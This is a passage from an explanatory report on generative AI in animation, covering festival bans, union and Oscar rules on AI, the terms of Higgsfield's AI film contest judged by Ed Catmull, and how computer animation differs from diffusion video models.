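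Henderson said the festival wanted to "stand by the creatives" who make animation a human art form, and to make its position clear to artists and audiences, as Lang (2026) reported in *Manchester Animation Festival Bans GenAI Films, Awards 'In Waves'*. The rule is stricter than what he had proposed in Skwigly a few months earlier, when he would have welcomed a film that used AI only for its final look as a hybrid, like a mixture of animation and live action. On the reported wording, Manchester would reject that film, as well as *Danse Macabre* and everything that Catmull's contest required entrants to generate in Cinema Studio.

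The ban concerns what ends up on screen, so Indie Shorts Mag's *Manchester Animation Festival Bans Generative AI Films for 2027* (2026) cautions against reading it as a ban on every AI-assisted workflow. A director could apparently still replace a storyboard artist with AI and enter the film, even though storyboarding is the work Hulsing lost. Filmmakers who break the rule don't get their entry fee back.

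Enforcement will depend heavily on filmmakers' honesty. In the week of Catmull's appointment, the director Eli Roth withdrew a claim that the animated sequences in *Ice Cream Man* were hand-drawn. According to Cartoon Brew, he only admitted using generative AI in a few scenes after credits surfaced that listed an AI effects firm.

Other festivals have gone in both directions:

- The British Animation Film Festival refuses work made "in whole or in part" with AI-generated content, including sound design.
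- Seattle's Sea Slug Animation Festival, then in its second year, shows only work that artists made themselves, according to The Stranger's *Slugs Not Slop* (2026).
- Annecy has no ban. On 12 June 2026 the French association Les Intervalles launched an open letter asking it to take a position, as Choppin (2026) reported in *Festival d'Annecy 2026*. The festival instead held a day of discussion towards a white paper due in 2029, according to Screen Daily (2026), which is a long time to wait in this field.

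The big awards are also more permissive than Manchester. Bafta accepts films made with generative AI if the human creative contribution is significant (Happy Mag, *Bafta opens awards to AI-assisted films*). Manchester submits to Bafta the British films it screens, so it now turns away some films that Bafta would consider.

### What refusal has achieved

Refusal has stopped particular projects, including *Punky Duck* and *Thanksgiving Day*. The latter, an AI-generated short by Igor Alferov, won a contest for AI animation, and part of the prize was a national run in cinemas before the main film. When people found out in February 2026, they complained to the cinema chain AMC, which pulled the short. AMC said it had never programmed the film, according to PetaPixel's *AI Film is Pulled From Theaters Following Backlash* (2026). No Film School's *AMC Just Pulled an AI Short Film from Screens After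 Backlash* explains that an outside company that sells pre-show material had booked it. The protest worked because AMC risked upsetting customers and had very little reason to defend the film.

Companies that have decided to invest show much less sign of being affected. Bleeding Cool's July article reported no change to the other two Amazon series. One of them, *Cupcake & Friends*, uses a character that the cartoonist Loryn Brantz created while working at BuzzFeed. She said BuzzFeed had gone ahead without her permission, and told her fans to boycott the company and all AI-generated animation. Henderson didn't expect the Gutierrez affair to "turn the tide", since AI videos such as *Fruit Love Island* had found a huge audience that didn't care how they were made.

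Gutierrez objects that refusal leaves the decisions to other people. He said in July that he had joined Amazon's programme to guarantee artists a seat at the table, and he predicted that "a lot of bad decisions" would now get made without them. The objection is serious, because if every artist with a conscience stays away, the people who remain will design the tools and set the pay. But one director with one series may have had little influence over Amazon anyway, and he never said publicly what he had obtained for other artists beyond a chance to take part.

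Refusing can also be a way of bargaining, as it is in a strike. The unions at Annecy denied that generative AI was a tool, and in the same statement they demanded informed consent, compensation and control over how AI systems use artists' work. These positions are in some tension, because payment can't fix a technology whose purpose is to get rid of artists. But this is an ordinary way to negotiate, since a company has little reason to offer terms to people who will work with it regardless.

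## The case for limited use on agreed terms

Some people in the middle of the dispute would let AI do part of the labour of making a film, provided that people still make the creative decisions. They also want artists to receive credit and pay, and to give consent before anyone uses their work. They want studios to disclose where they used AI. Katzenberg also asks for consent, credit and pay, but he welcomes the change and mostly wants artists to bargain over it. The middle group is warier of the change and would keep AI in a supporting role.

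Unions have already signed contracts with terms like these, so readers can check what effect the terms have when a studio wants to use AI.

### Pete Docter and AI as an aid

Pete Docter, Pixar's chief creative officer, is probably the best-known animator to describe AI as useful but limited. In March 2025 he told The Hollywood Reporter that it would be a "game changer", though most powerful in the hands of artists and storytellers. His main reservation, as Cartoon Brew reported it, was that AI "doesn't create anything new". In a longer extract in Animation Magazine, Docter said that AI "sands the edges down" and makes things average. He thought that could be useful for some work, but not for a film made from a personal angle.

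His complaint in 2024 was more practical. He said that getting consistent results from AI was "pretty problematic", according to The Ankler's *Pixar's Pete Docter Doesn't Know Where Cinema is Going Either*. Consistency matters a lot in a feature because a character has to look the same in every shot. According to the same article, Pixar had by then used AI for nearly a decade, in technical ways that bear little resemblance to the AI clips people share online.

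One of those uses is rendering, the stage at which a computer calculates the finished picture. Culture Slate's *Pixar's Chief Creative Officer Shares Insider Strategies*, a fan site report from around June 2025, says that a single frame can take thirty to forty hours and that AI shortens this. The report describes artists doing this work "by hand", but computers do it. A 90-minute film has about 130,000 frames, so at thirty hours each it would need nearly four million hours of computing. Docter said Pixar's use of AI wasn't "jeopardizing anybody's job", according to How To Disney, another fan site.

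People quote Docter as saying that AI is safe for jobs, but how far his remark applies depends on which kind of AI he meant. The claim is believable for rendering, where AI mostly saves computer time. It is much less reassuring about video models, which can produce the movement that an animator would otherwise create.

Docter's view that AI creates nothing new is also a weak reason to limit it. A generated clip is usually a new picture, even when its style is familiar, and Docter was describing the tools of early 2025. Katzenberg thought the pictures were slop until mid-2026, when he changed his mind. If mediocre work is the only reason to keep AI in a supporting role, that reason weakens as models improve, whereas an animator's case for consent and pay doesn't depend on how good the pictures are.

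Docter did not mention consent or pay in the March 2025 extracts. His boss Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, came slightly closer that month when he told shareholders that the company was taking care to protect its intellectual property, respect its creators and consider its customers. But he also said AI was already making Disney more efficient.

No public comment on AI by Docter from 2026 has turned up. The closest Pixar source found is DisneyExaminer's February interview with Daniel Chong and Nicole Grindle, the director and producer of *Hoppers*, about AI and its potential use at the studio.

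### What the Animation Guild obtained

The Animation Guild's master agreement covers major studios including DreamWorks, Warner Bros. and Disney's television animation business. It expires on 31 July 2027, according to the guild's contracts page. Walt Disney Animation Studios, which makes Disney's animated features, has a separate contract that expires on 31 October 2027. The page does not name Pixar, so these contracts might not cover Docter's own animators.

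Three members of the guild's negotiating committee opposed the master agreement because they thought its AI terms were too weak to prevent job losses. The guild's board replied that the three were a minority, and members approved the deal by a supermajority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024). *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* reported two large gaps: animators could not opt out of using generative AI or stop their work from being used to train it.

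The Disney Animation contract, which The Animation Guild (2026) has put online, has AI clauses that took effect on 29 June 2025. Under them, the studio must:

- give employees written notice before asking them to use generative AI
- discuss the decision with an employee who asks, including possible alternatives, if the production schedule leaves time
- tell writers when it knowingly gives them AI-generated material as the basis for a script
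- pay for an employee's legal defence if someone sues over AI work done for the studio, provided that the employee followed its policies
- meet the union at least twice a year, on request, and identify significant AI tools that it uses or plans to use and that may affect workers

The union can send at most eight people to those meetings, and they must sign confidentiality agreements. An ordinary animator may therefore learn very little about what the studio disclosed.

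The studio keeps most of the power. It can use AI for creative work, require employees to use it, and test new systems on real productions. If the union believes the studio has broken the AI clauses, it can take the dispute to an arbitrator, an outside decision-maker whose ruling both sides accept. The arbitrator cannot prohibit or restrict the use of AI, so the union can expect at most some other remedy, such as money.

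The clauses require individual consent before the studio scans an employee's face or voice for use in a film, and the studio can't make that consent a condition of the job. They give animators no similar right over their drawings or character movement. An animator who records a temporary voice for a character therefore has more control over the recording than over the animation, which seems backwards for an animators' contract.

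People outside the guild's contracts get none of this, including freelancers at studios that haven't signed and artists whose pictures a technology company has already used for training.

### What actors and writers added in 2026

Actors won a stronger restriction on replacement. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated over "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that don't copy a particular actor. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, whose creators promote it as an actress. Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of voting members approved the film and television contract. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

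Under the contract, a producer who wants a synthetic performer in a role that a union actor could play must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic brings "significant additional value". The alternatives it is compared with include a digital replica of a real actor, which would require that actor's consent and pay. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor's lost wages. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so how the term is applied will depend largely on the first few disputes.

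Producers can still use a synthetic performer if they meet that test. The studios refused a simpler proposal, the "Tilly Tax", which would have required a production to pay the union what a human actor would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the payment was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

None of this protects animators. Voice actors in television animation also work under separate agreements. The 2023 agreement required producers to notify the union and bargain when they used a synthetic voice in place of an actor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024).

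Writers focused on the use of their work to train AI. The Writers Guild of America's new main contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 and keeps the AI protections writers won in 2023. If a company licenses writers' scripts, or the films and programmes based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system, it must now notify the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including whether writers should be paid, according to its *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a guide to the contract.

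The company can still sell the licence, and the summary mentions no guaranteed payment or right for a writer to refuse. It also doesn't cover AI developers that take scripts without asking, because no studio has granted a licence to notify the union about. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* rightly called the summary "fairly light" on AI. Many animation writers don't get even these terms, since they work under Animation Guild contracts, as Disney Animation's writers do.

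### The Oscars rule

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, also accepts AI within limits. Under rules it approved on 1 May 2026 for films released that year, an acting nomination requires a credited role that was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and a writing nomination requires a screenplay by a human author. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) also lets the Academy ask filmmakers for more information about their use of generative AI.

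Elsewhere, the Academy leaves the decision to its voters. The Slop, a news site, quotes the Academy as saying that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances. In *Most mainstream films already use AI*, Binns and Thomas (2026) stress that the rules don't ban AI and that voters have to judge whether people substantially directed the creative work.

The requirement for a human performance treats animators rather oddly, because it applies only to the acting awards. An animator decides when a character hesitates or looks away, and many would call that acting. Yet an animated feature could contain generated movement and still compete. A festival with a rule like Manchester's would reject such a film.

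### What an animator would be owed for a generated shot

Suppose an animator at Disney Animation would normally spend two 40-hour weeks on a shot. In December 2026, the studio asks the animator to generate it with AI instead, and the job takes one eight-hour day.

The contract's minimum rate for an experienced animator has been $64.93 an hour since 1 November. The animator would earn at least $519.44 for the generated shot, compared with $5,194.40 for two weeks of ordinary work. Using AI doesn't lower the hourly rate or affect any right to a credit. The animator should also get notice before AI is used, and legal protection afterwards.

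The studio would owe nothing for the nine working days it saved. A salaried animator would presumably spend those days on other shots, so the loss might not appear until the studio needed fewer people. In a layoff, the studio considers length of service, merit and other factors, but it makes the final decision.

The animator would be worse off if the studio gave the job to somebody else. The AI clauses attach no fee to the shot itself, so an animator who didn't work on it would be paid nothing for it, even if the model had been trained on the animator's earlier scenes. The union could ask to negotiate over the effect on its members. A separate article on technological change might also protect the animator, but a temporary test wouldn't trigger it.

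One clause does address replacement, by barring the studio from requiring an employee to supply prompts in a way that displaces another employee covered by the contract. This could help if the studio made one animator hand over prompts and then dismissed a colleague whose work the prompts replaced. But the union would have to show that the prompts led to the dismissal, which would be difficult when the studio was cutting jobs for several reasons. The clause also doesn't seem to cover prompts that an employee volunteers.

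An animator whom the studio chose to lead the development of a new technology or process would get at least 5% above the standard minimum, or about $68.18 an hour. Someone who only used the resulting tool would get the ordinary rate.

### Objections from both sides

People who refuse AI can argue that these terms come too late. The Disney clauses apply only from June 2025, and the writers' notice applies when a company licenses their work. Neither removes anyone's pictures from an existing model. Developers can retrain a model without particular works, but a union contract with a film studio can't make an outside technology company do so.

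This is the most serious weakness in the middle position, because the studios that sign the contracts are often not the companies that trained the models. A studio can promise its own animators good conditions while using a model trained on the work of thousands of other artists who get nothing. It could agree to buy only from developers that had obtained permission, but Disney's AI clauses don't require that, and no such promise appears in the coverage of the actors' and writers' deals.

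Terms agreed after a model has been trained can still be worth having. An artist who can't have a picture removed from the model might accept payment for the picture's use, and would prefer to be asked next time. Neither payment nor a request for permission will persuade someone who objects to the technology itself.

Advocates of AI worry instead that studios that accept terms will fall behind those that don't. Albert Cheng, who runs Amazon MGM's AI division, thinks AI could cut the cost of a show to half, or almost a fifth, of what it is now, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, expects a dispute over a synthetic performer to take about a month and hopes the delay will discourage producers, but someone making a film at home with a Higgsfield subscription doesn't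 have to go through that process.

For animation, though, the contracts impose very little delay. Disney only has to give notice and sometimes hold a discussion before going ahead. Amazon pays writers under the Writers Guild contract, but it has still built AI tools and approved series made with them. Studios also have their own reasons to be careful. The Disney contract lets the studio reject AI work that could make a film harder to copyright, and saving money on a shot isn't worthwhile if the studio can't stop others from copying it.

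The advocates' objection would be much stronger against terms that gave artists real control over training, because those terms could raise costs or keep a useful model out of a production. Animators haven't obtained such terms. Their master agreement expires almost three years before the writers' and actors' contracts, so they will negotiate again first. They could reasonably ask for a version of the actors' test, which would require a studio to justify replacing an animator before doing so.

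## Was the contest a test of films or a promotion for Higgsfield?

The contest was both. Catmull and the other jurors had a fairly ordinary judging job, but almost everything entrants had to do before that stage also advertised Higgsfield's platform or brought people to it. Cartoon Brew reported on 5 August that the company was running the contest to promote the platform, and the published terms support that.

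Higgsfield wrote those terms without negotiating them and could change them at its discretion, whereas the terms in the union contracts were negotiated. The fullest version of the contest terms is the official rules, which Higgsfield last updated on 16 September 2026, the day entries closed.

### What entrants had to do

Entrants worked alone or in teams of up to four, and each film had to run for at least three minutes. Entrants had to generate every AI image and video clip inside a Cinema Studio project on Higgsfield's site. They could use any model available there, but they could be disqualified for generating a shot anywhere else.

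This restriction let Higgsfield check whether entrants were submitting someone else's work. Each project kept a history of what the entrant had generated, which Higgsfield could compare with the finished film. A contest with a first prize of $500,000 needs some check of that kind.

Higgsfield could have done it another way, though. Lumara Film Festival (2026), a smaller contest for AI films, let entrants use any AI platform, even though the AI company Venice was one of its two presenters. It reserved only one award for films made with Venice. Lumara drew just over 700 entries and offered about $100,000 in cash, so cheating was less of a concern.

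Higgsfield's rule on sound was stricter and odder. Entrants had to make all music, dialogue and sound effects with AI, and couldn't use a recorded instrument, a human voice or a tune they had written themselves. Yet they could build and animate a character by hand in the 3D program Blender, and they could reuse material from Higgsfield's own film *Hell Grind*.

Higgsfield gave no reason for this rule. Entrants could use any AI audio tool, so the rule didn't push them towards Higgsfield's own product. The company may have wanted to avoid music with complicated ownership, but that wouldn't explain banning tracks that entrants owned outright. More likely, it wanted films that would demonstrate production with AI from start to finish. That makes sense for a showcase, but the restriction is strange in a contest that judged films partly on their sound.

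Entrants also couldn't include any real person's face or voice, even their own and even with consent. This kept out deepfakes but also meant that no actor could perform in a film.

Advertising Higgsfield was a condition of entry. The finished film had to carry the company's watermark and a "packshot", the branded image that closes an advertisement. Entrants had to post the film publicly on Instagram, YouTube, X or Reddit and leave it there until the festival ended, and anyone with a private account could be disqualified. The jury was not supposed to consider how well the post did.

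Still, making a film for the contest took more than one good prompt. The version of Cinema Studio that Higgsfield replaced in October made clips of up to 15 seconds, according to Higgsfield (2026). If entrants used that version, a three-minute film made entirely from generated video needed at least twelve clips, and probably many more to allow for discarded ones. Entrants also had to plan the shots, keep the characters consistent and edit the clips together.

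### How films reached the jury

Higgsfield's staff first checked that each film met the rules. An eligible film could then reach the shortlist in two ways.

Higgsfield's creative team picked films for the shortlist using the jury's four criteria, and up to fifty more could come from the Race, a public ranking of unfinished work. To compete in the Race, entrants published a scene, a poster and a short description. Higgsfield promised in *Create in Public*, the page explaining the process, that its own picks would not take any of those fifty places. It didn't say how many films it would pick, so the public's share of the shortlist is unknown.

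Only paying subscribers could vote in the Race. Higgsfield also counted followers and comments in the ranking, and kept the weighting secret. Its guide of 10 August promised that follower counts wouldn't matter. That may have been true of the jury's decisions, but followers could help a project reach the jury.

Higgsfield also helped some contestants while the contest was running. It could give a public project up to 100,000 credits to spend on its platform, without an application or published criteria. Higgsfield chose much of the shortlist, so it could help pay for some of the films competing for a place on it. Its creative partners and contractors could also enter if they had no part in the judging.

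None of this is evidence of favouritism, and some of the rules protected entrants. Staff could remove a shortlisted film for breaking the rules, but not because they disliked it. Eligible projects also became public after the deadline, so viewers could compare the shortlist with the films that missed out.

The jurors needed somebody to narrow the field. If the festival had attracted as many films as Higgsfield's previous contest, watching them all in the six days available would have taken at least 438 hours, or 73 hours a day. Most festivals have selectors for this reason, but the selectors don't usually work for the company that sells the film-making tools, as they did here.

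Catmull could therefore choose only among films that Higgsfield's staff or the public ranking had sent to the jury. If staff had rejected an excellent film because it made the software look bad, he would not have seen it as a juror.

Under the official rules, if a winning film had to be removed, its replacement would come from a "creative team / jury ranking". That wording is left over from the earlier plan for staff to help pick the winners, and it leaves unclear whether staff had some say in the order.

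Higgsfield changed its strategy for choosing jurors. For its previous contest, it mostly recruited people who already worked with AI or visual effects, including the AI studio Secret Level and PJ Ace, who runs the AI advertising company Genre.ai. Higgsfield's *The Largest AI Film Competition Highlights Emerging Trends in Global AI Filmmaking* (2026) lists them all. They probably knew more about making AI video than Catmull, Papamichael, Anderson and Proyas did, but the new jurors were much better known outside the AI business.

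### What entrants gave Higgsfield

Entrants kept whatever copyright the law gave them in their films. By submitting, they also gave Higgsfield a permanent, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use those films without payment.

The licence lets Higgsfield use all or part of any entry, including losing films, to publicise the festival and to promote its own products in marketing videos, product pages, presentations and paid advertisements. The licence is non-exclusive, so a filmmaker can still sell the film to somebody else, although a distributor may be less interested in a film that anyone can already watch online.

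ContentGrip, which generally admired the contest as marketing, described the result as a marketing library paid for by the prize pool. That seems fair. A festival might reasonably want clips to publicise next year's event, but using a losing entry to advertise software forever is a much larger request. The festival licence doesn't include training AI models among its permitted uses. Entrants also had to accept Higgsfield's separate general terms of service.

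People have confused two different rules about prompts:

- **Visibility applied to everyone.** After the deadline, anyone on Higgsfield's site could open an eligible project and see the film, the prompts, the generation history and the assets kept in it.
- **Permission to reuse prompts was optional under the later rules.** An entrant could switch on Open-Source Mode, which let other registered users copy and adapt the project's prompts, but only to generate things on Higgsfield's site. It gave them no right to reuse the pictures or clips.

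An entrant who left Open-Source Mode off still had limited protection against copying. A rival who could read a prompt could write a similar one, and Higgsfield said it would not investigate or settle disputes between entrants about copying. But a beginner could learn a lot from seeing how a good film was made, and Higgsfield would benefit too, since every project was also a tutorial for its software.

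Entrants also took on legal risk. They agreed to indemnify Higgsfield against claims over their films, and the rules contain no exception for problems caused by a model Higgsfield supplied. Under Disney Animation's union contract, by contrast, the studio usually pays for the legal defence.

### How the terms changed

Some criticisms of the contest were accurate at first but out of date a few days later. Creative Bloq's *Pixar co-founder's new AI role is reigniting animation's biggest debate* reported the early terms on 7 August. Higgsfield published its guide on 10 August and later republished it, changing the deadline but not the publication date.

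| Version | Subscription needed to enter? | Deadline for films | Access to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Bloq, 7 August | Yes | – | Other users get reuse rights |
| Higgsfield's guide, 10 August | No | 3 September | Others can open projects and learn from them |
| ContentGrip, later in August | No | 3 September | Open-source by default |
| Higgsfield's page on public projects, undated | – | 14 September | – |
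| Higgsfield's revised guide, undated | No | 15 September | Others can open projects and learn from them |
| Higgsfield's official rules, updated 16 September | No | 16 September | Visible to all, with reuse optional |

Higgsfield had reserved the right to extend the deadline. The extra time probably helped people who were struggling to finish, but it was less welcome to anyone who had rushed to meet the first date. The September rules still describe a generation period of about 24 days, which fits the original timetable, although the period had grown to 37 days by then.

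Dropping the subscription requirement was an improvement, but it didn't necessarily make the contest free. The rules don't guarantee enough free generation to make a three-minute film, and Higgsfield offered credit grants to help people finish, which suggests that finishing could cost money.

Voting still required a subscription. Higgsfield encouraged entrants to ask their followers to vote for them, so a filmmaker campaigning for the $100,000 Audience Choice Award was also asking people to become Higgsfield customers. In mid-October, Higgsfield advertised the vote on its home page alongside a discount for people who signed up.

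### What the prizes were worth

Four of the 14 prizes accounted for $900,000 of the $1 million. First place was worth $500,000, second place $200,000, and third place and the Audience Choice Award $100,000 each. The other ten winners were due $10,000 apiece.

No entry count has turned up. If the festival drew as many films as the previous contest, for which Advanced Television reported 8,752, about one film in 625 would win a prize, and the prize money would average $114 per entry. These odds are per film rather than per person, since an entrant could submit any number of films but win only once.

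Higgsfield's previous contest, *Make Your Action Scene*, awarded $500,000 to 23 winners, or about one for every 381 films entered. First prize was $150,000. For the festival, Higgsfield doubled the total and more than tripled the top prize while cutting the number of winners. The larger prizes make a better headline, but an ordinary entrant's chances of winning would be worse unless far fewer people entered.

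At the annualised revenue Higgsfield reported in August, $1 million was about half a day's sales. For that money, it would have bought the right to use 8,752 entries in advertising, which amount to at least 438 hours of film, at about $38 a minute. Much of that footage would presumably be useless, but advertising agencies can't usually get mediocre footage at that price.

Some of the prize money may also return to Higgsfield. After the previous contest, the company announced that one of the top winners was spending the prize on its platform to make a feature film.

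A promotional contest can still find good filmmakers. Nikolay Shestak came second in Higgsfield's previous contest with *CUPID*, and in October 2026 he won the $450,000 Grand Prix at an AI film festival in Kazakhstan, according to The Korea Times' *Astana AI Film Festival crowns winners, $450,000 Grand Prize goes to Latvia* (2026). A different jury chose him from 8,067 entries. Shestak was already an established actor and filmmaker, so Higgsfield can't claim to have discovered him, but his later win suggests that its jury recognized real ability.

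The Korea Times called the Kazakh event the world's largest international contest for AI films, although Higgsfield's previous contest had drawn 685 more entries.

### How Higgsfield described Catmull

Higgsfield listed Catmull on its contest page as a "5x Oscar winner". This is defensible if "Oscar" means any award from the Academy, but it gives the wrong impression of what he won them for.

Catmull's Academy honours are for science and engineering. They recognise work on the RenderMan rendering software, on combining digital images and on subdivision surfaces, and they include the Gordon E. Sawyer Award for his technological contributions to film. He shared several with colleagues. The Academy gives a statuette for only some of its technical awards and a plaque or certificate for others. If only statuettes count, Catmull has two Oscars: an Award of Merit for rendering and the Sawyer award.

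Catmull has never won an Oscar for directing or producing a film. The contest page put "5x Oscar winner" close to "Executive producer of Toy Story", so a casual reader could easily assume he had. The awards are a great achievement, but they are better evidence that he can judge a rendering program than a short film. His decades of running Pixar are more relevant to the jury.

The description of Catmull on X as "the man who invented 3D graphics" is wrong. Researchers had been using computers to draw three-dimensional objects for years when he modelled his hand in 1972. Ivan Sutherland, who taught at Utah while Catmull was there, had demonstrated a headset that displayed simple 3D shapes in 1968. Henri Gouraud, another Utah student, had published a method for shading curved surfaces in 1971. Catmull also shares credit for the Catmull-Clark surface with his collaborator, Jim Clark.

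Catmull's contributions are substantial without exaggeration. Higgsfield also exaggerated Anderson's, calling him the man who brought video games to the big screen, although *Super Mario Bros.* reached cinemas in 1993, two years before his *Mortal Kombat*.

There is no known evidence that Catmull wrote or approved either description. A company's marketing department can easily exaggerate without consulting a juror, though Catmull could have asked for a correction.

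### The missing results

In mid-October, Higgsfield's home page showed shortlisted films, including *The Incredible Mr. Goodnight*, *The Patch* and *The Valley of Ruins*, below an invitation to vote. Voting closed at the end of 15 October, a day after the jury was due to finish.

The winners' names were due in late October, but by early December neither the names nor any juror's comments on the films had turned up. Higgsfield may have named the winners in a social media post that the press did not cover, or it may be late in announcing them.

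The payment rules could explain a delay in paying the winners, but they would not stop Higgsfield from publishing the winners' names. Winners had 14 days after notification to prove their identity and eligibility, and Higgsfield then had 45 days to pay. Somebody notified on 31 October might therefore wait until 29 December and still be paid within the rules.

The silence is surprising because Higgsfield publicised its previous results widely. It issued a press release naming the top three films and posted jurors' remarks on the contest page. PJ Ace called the winner, *GRANDMA vs WASP*, "Hilarious!", and Jason Zada of Secret Level praised the story in *CUPID*. A similar remark from Catmull would be useful because nobody outside the jury knows what he looks for in an AI film or whether he thought any of these were good.

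### What Catmull's name endorsed

By joining the jury, Catmull endorsed the idea that AI-generated films deserve serious judgement. He also lent his reputation to a company that was obviously going to use his name in its advertising. He has enough experience of the film business to have expected that, even if he didn't see the wording of the ads beforehand.

Judging the films didn't commit Catmull to the view that Cinema Studio is a good product. PJ Ace, who also judged the contest, praised the product in Higgsfield's press release about it, saying that it had "really leveled the playing field". No comparable quotation from Catmull has surfaced. His role also didn't make him responsible for which films staff left off the shortlist, and it doesn't show whether he thinks AI should replace animators.

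Catmull is harder to separate from the rules. He didn't write them, but Higgsfield published them about two months before the jury was due to start work, so he could have read them and withdrawn. If he went ahead, he accepted a contest in which losing filmmakers supplied free advertising and no human musician or voice actor could take part. He would have the most trouble defending the second rule, because he has spent much of his career arguing that artists and engineers should work together.

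## Is generative AI like the earlier move to computer animation?

Catmull's place on the jury encouraged people to see AI films as the next *Toy Story*, and other advocates make the same comparison without relying on him. In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, the producer Cary Woods (2026) lists sound, digital cameras and computer-generated effects as earlier upheavals and points out that none of them removed the need for creative vision. That is true, but it is weak reassurance, because a director's vision can survive a change that eliminates most of the crew's jobs.

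Generative AI resembles computer animation in how artists reacted to it and in some of what it lets them do. The two are much less alike in how they make a picture.

### How artists make a computer-animated shot

In computer animation, somebody first has to get a shape into the computer. For his 1972 film, Catmull put his left hand in plaster. He didn't know to cover the back of his hand with Vaseline, so the plaster stuck and he had to free himself with a knife, he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edwin Catmull* (2013). He then laboriously converted the cast into numbers and wrote a program to move the digital hand. He chose a hand because it was difficult, at a time when most digital objects were simple and robotic.

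A 3D model is a list of points in space, joined by edges into flat faces. A model with few faces looks like a cut gemstone, but placing thousands of points by hand takes a long time. Catmull-Clark subdivision, which dates from 1978, avoids this by smoothing a coarse shape. In Cesium's *Ed Catmull on the Metaverse*, Catmull calls it the main modelling system in film and effects work.

In each round of smoothing, the program adds a point at the centre of every face and another near the middle of every edge. It also moves each original point P to a new position:

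(F + 2R + (n − 3)P) / n

Here n is the number of edges that meet at P, F is the average of the centres of the faces around P, and R is the average of the midpoints of those edges.

In a cube centred at zero with a corner at (1, 1, 1), three edges meet at that corner, so n is 3 and the last term disappears. The centres of the three faces are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which average to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The midpoints of the three edges are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which average to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Each coordinate therefore becomes (1/3 + 4/3) / 3, and the corner moves inwards to (5/9, 5/9, 5/9). After one round the cube has 24 faces instead of six and already looks a lot like a ball.

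Anyone can do this sum with a pencil and get the same answer. Nothing in it depends on anybody else's cubes.

The later steps also follow instructions that people wrote. For example, Computer Graphics World's *The Sky's the Limit* (2005) describes how Disney made *Chicken Little* (2005), its first fully computer-animated feature without Pixar. Artists built the main character from 5,636 polygons, the small flat faces of a model, and smoothed them with subdivision. A Disney program then grew more than 76,000 feathers on him along guide curves.

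The next step was the rig, a digital skeleton with controls that an animator can move. The animators got about 80% of the way to a facial pose with ready-made expressions, then used extra controls on the beak and brows for the rest.

The animator then poses the character at chosen frames, known as keys, and the program calculates the frames between them. If a hand is at height 0 on frame 1 and height 8 on frame 9, the simplest calculation puts it at height 4 on frame 5. A curve can instead make the hand start and stop gradually. Jason Ryan, a supervising animator, had worked roughly like this on Disney's earlier *Dinosaur*, with keys at frames 1 and 9 and a curve setting the motion between them. For *Chicken Little* he wanted the snappy movement of an old Disney cartoon, so the animators set a key on almost every frame.

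Lighting artists place virtual lamps around the set, much as a film crew would. On *Chicken Little* they sometimes also shone real light through materials and used footage of the shadows. Finally, the computer renders the shot by calculating the colour of each pixel. As part of this, Catmull's Z-buffer determines which surface is visible at each pixel by storing the distance to the nearest one found so far. If a cup is three metres away and the program then reaches a table four metres away, it compares the two distances and keeps the cup.

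The computer fills in a great deal here, including most of the feathers, and it can be hard to direct. Peter De Mund, an effects artist who had come from hand-drawn animation, sculpted some of the film's splashes frame by frame and finished faster than most colleagues would have by adjusting a water simulation. But if an elbow bends the wrong way, an animator can find that elbow in the file and bend it back.

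### How a video model makes a shot

A video model also does arithmetic, but nobody writes the rule that turns noise into a picture of an elbow. Developers train the model by correcting its estimates of the noise, and these corrections adjust the internal numbers that determine how it turns noise into a picture.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the random noise is −0.5. The developers' program adds 0.6 of the brightness to 0.8 of the noise, which gives 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. The model receives the 0.08 and estimates the noise as, say, −0.4. Working backwards from that estimate gives a brightness of (0.08 + 0.32) / 0.6, or about 0.67, which is too dark. Training adjusts the model's numbers so that its next estimate should be a little closer.

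The model could only guess from a single pixel, so it also uses the surrounding pixels, the other frames and a description of the clip. Many systems work on a compressed version of the video, but the idea is the same. Once the model has trained on enough clips, its numbers reflect patterns such as how fur moves in wind. Unlike the Catmull-Clark formula, those numbers mean very little to a person reading them.

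As the program removes noise from a new shot, the broad layout tends to appear first and the fine texture later. The program also uses arithmetic to apply the prompt at each step. In one common method, the model makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. If the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance strength of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. A higher strength usually makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, but too much can make it look harsh or unnatural.

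A prompt such as "a tired woman types at her desk" doesn't determine details such as which finger lands first, how long she pauses or where the lamp's shadow falls. The model fills these in from patterns in its training data, and different starting noise will produce a different performance. Albergotti (2026), in *Hollywood shouldn't fear AI*, similarly says that generative AI guesses at physics from a huge amount of real footage instead of modelling it. He is relaxed about this and thinks a film that uses AI to adjust scenes built by artists is closer to a faster kind of computer effects.

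A filmmaker can take back some of the decisions by writing a longer prompt or supplying a reference picture. Supplying the movement as well gives the filmmaker the most control.

### How Connie He's team made *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*

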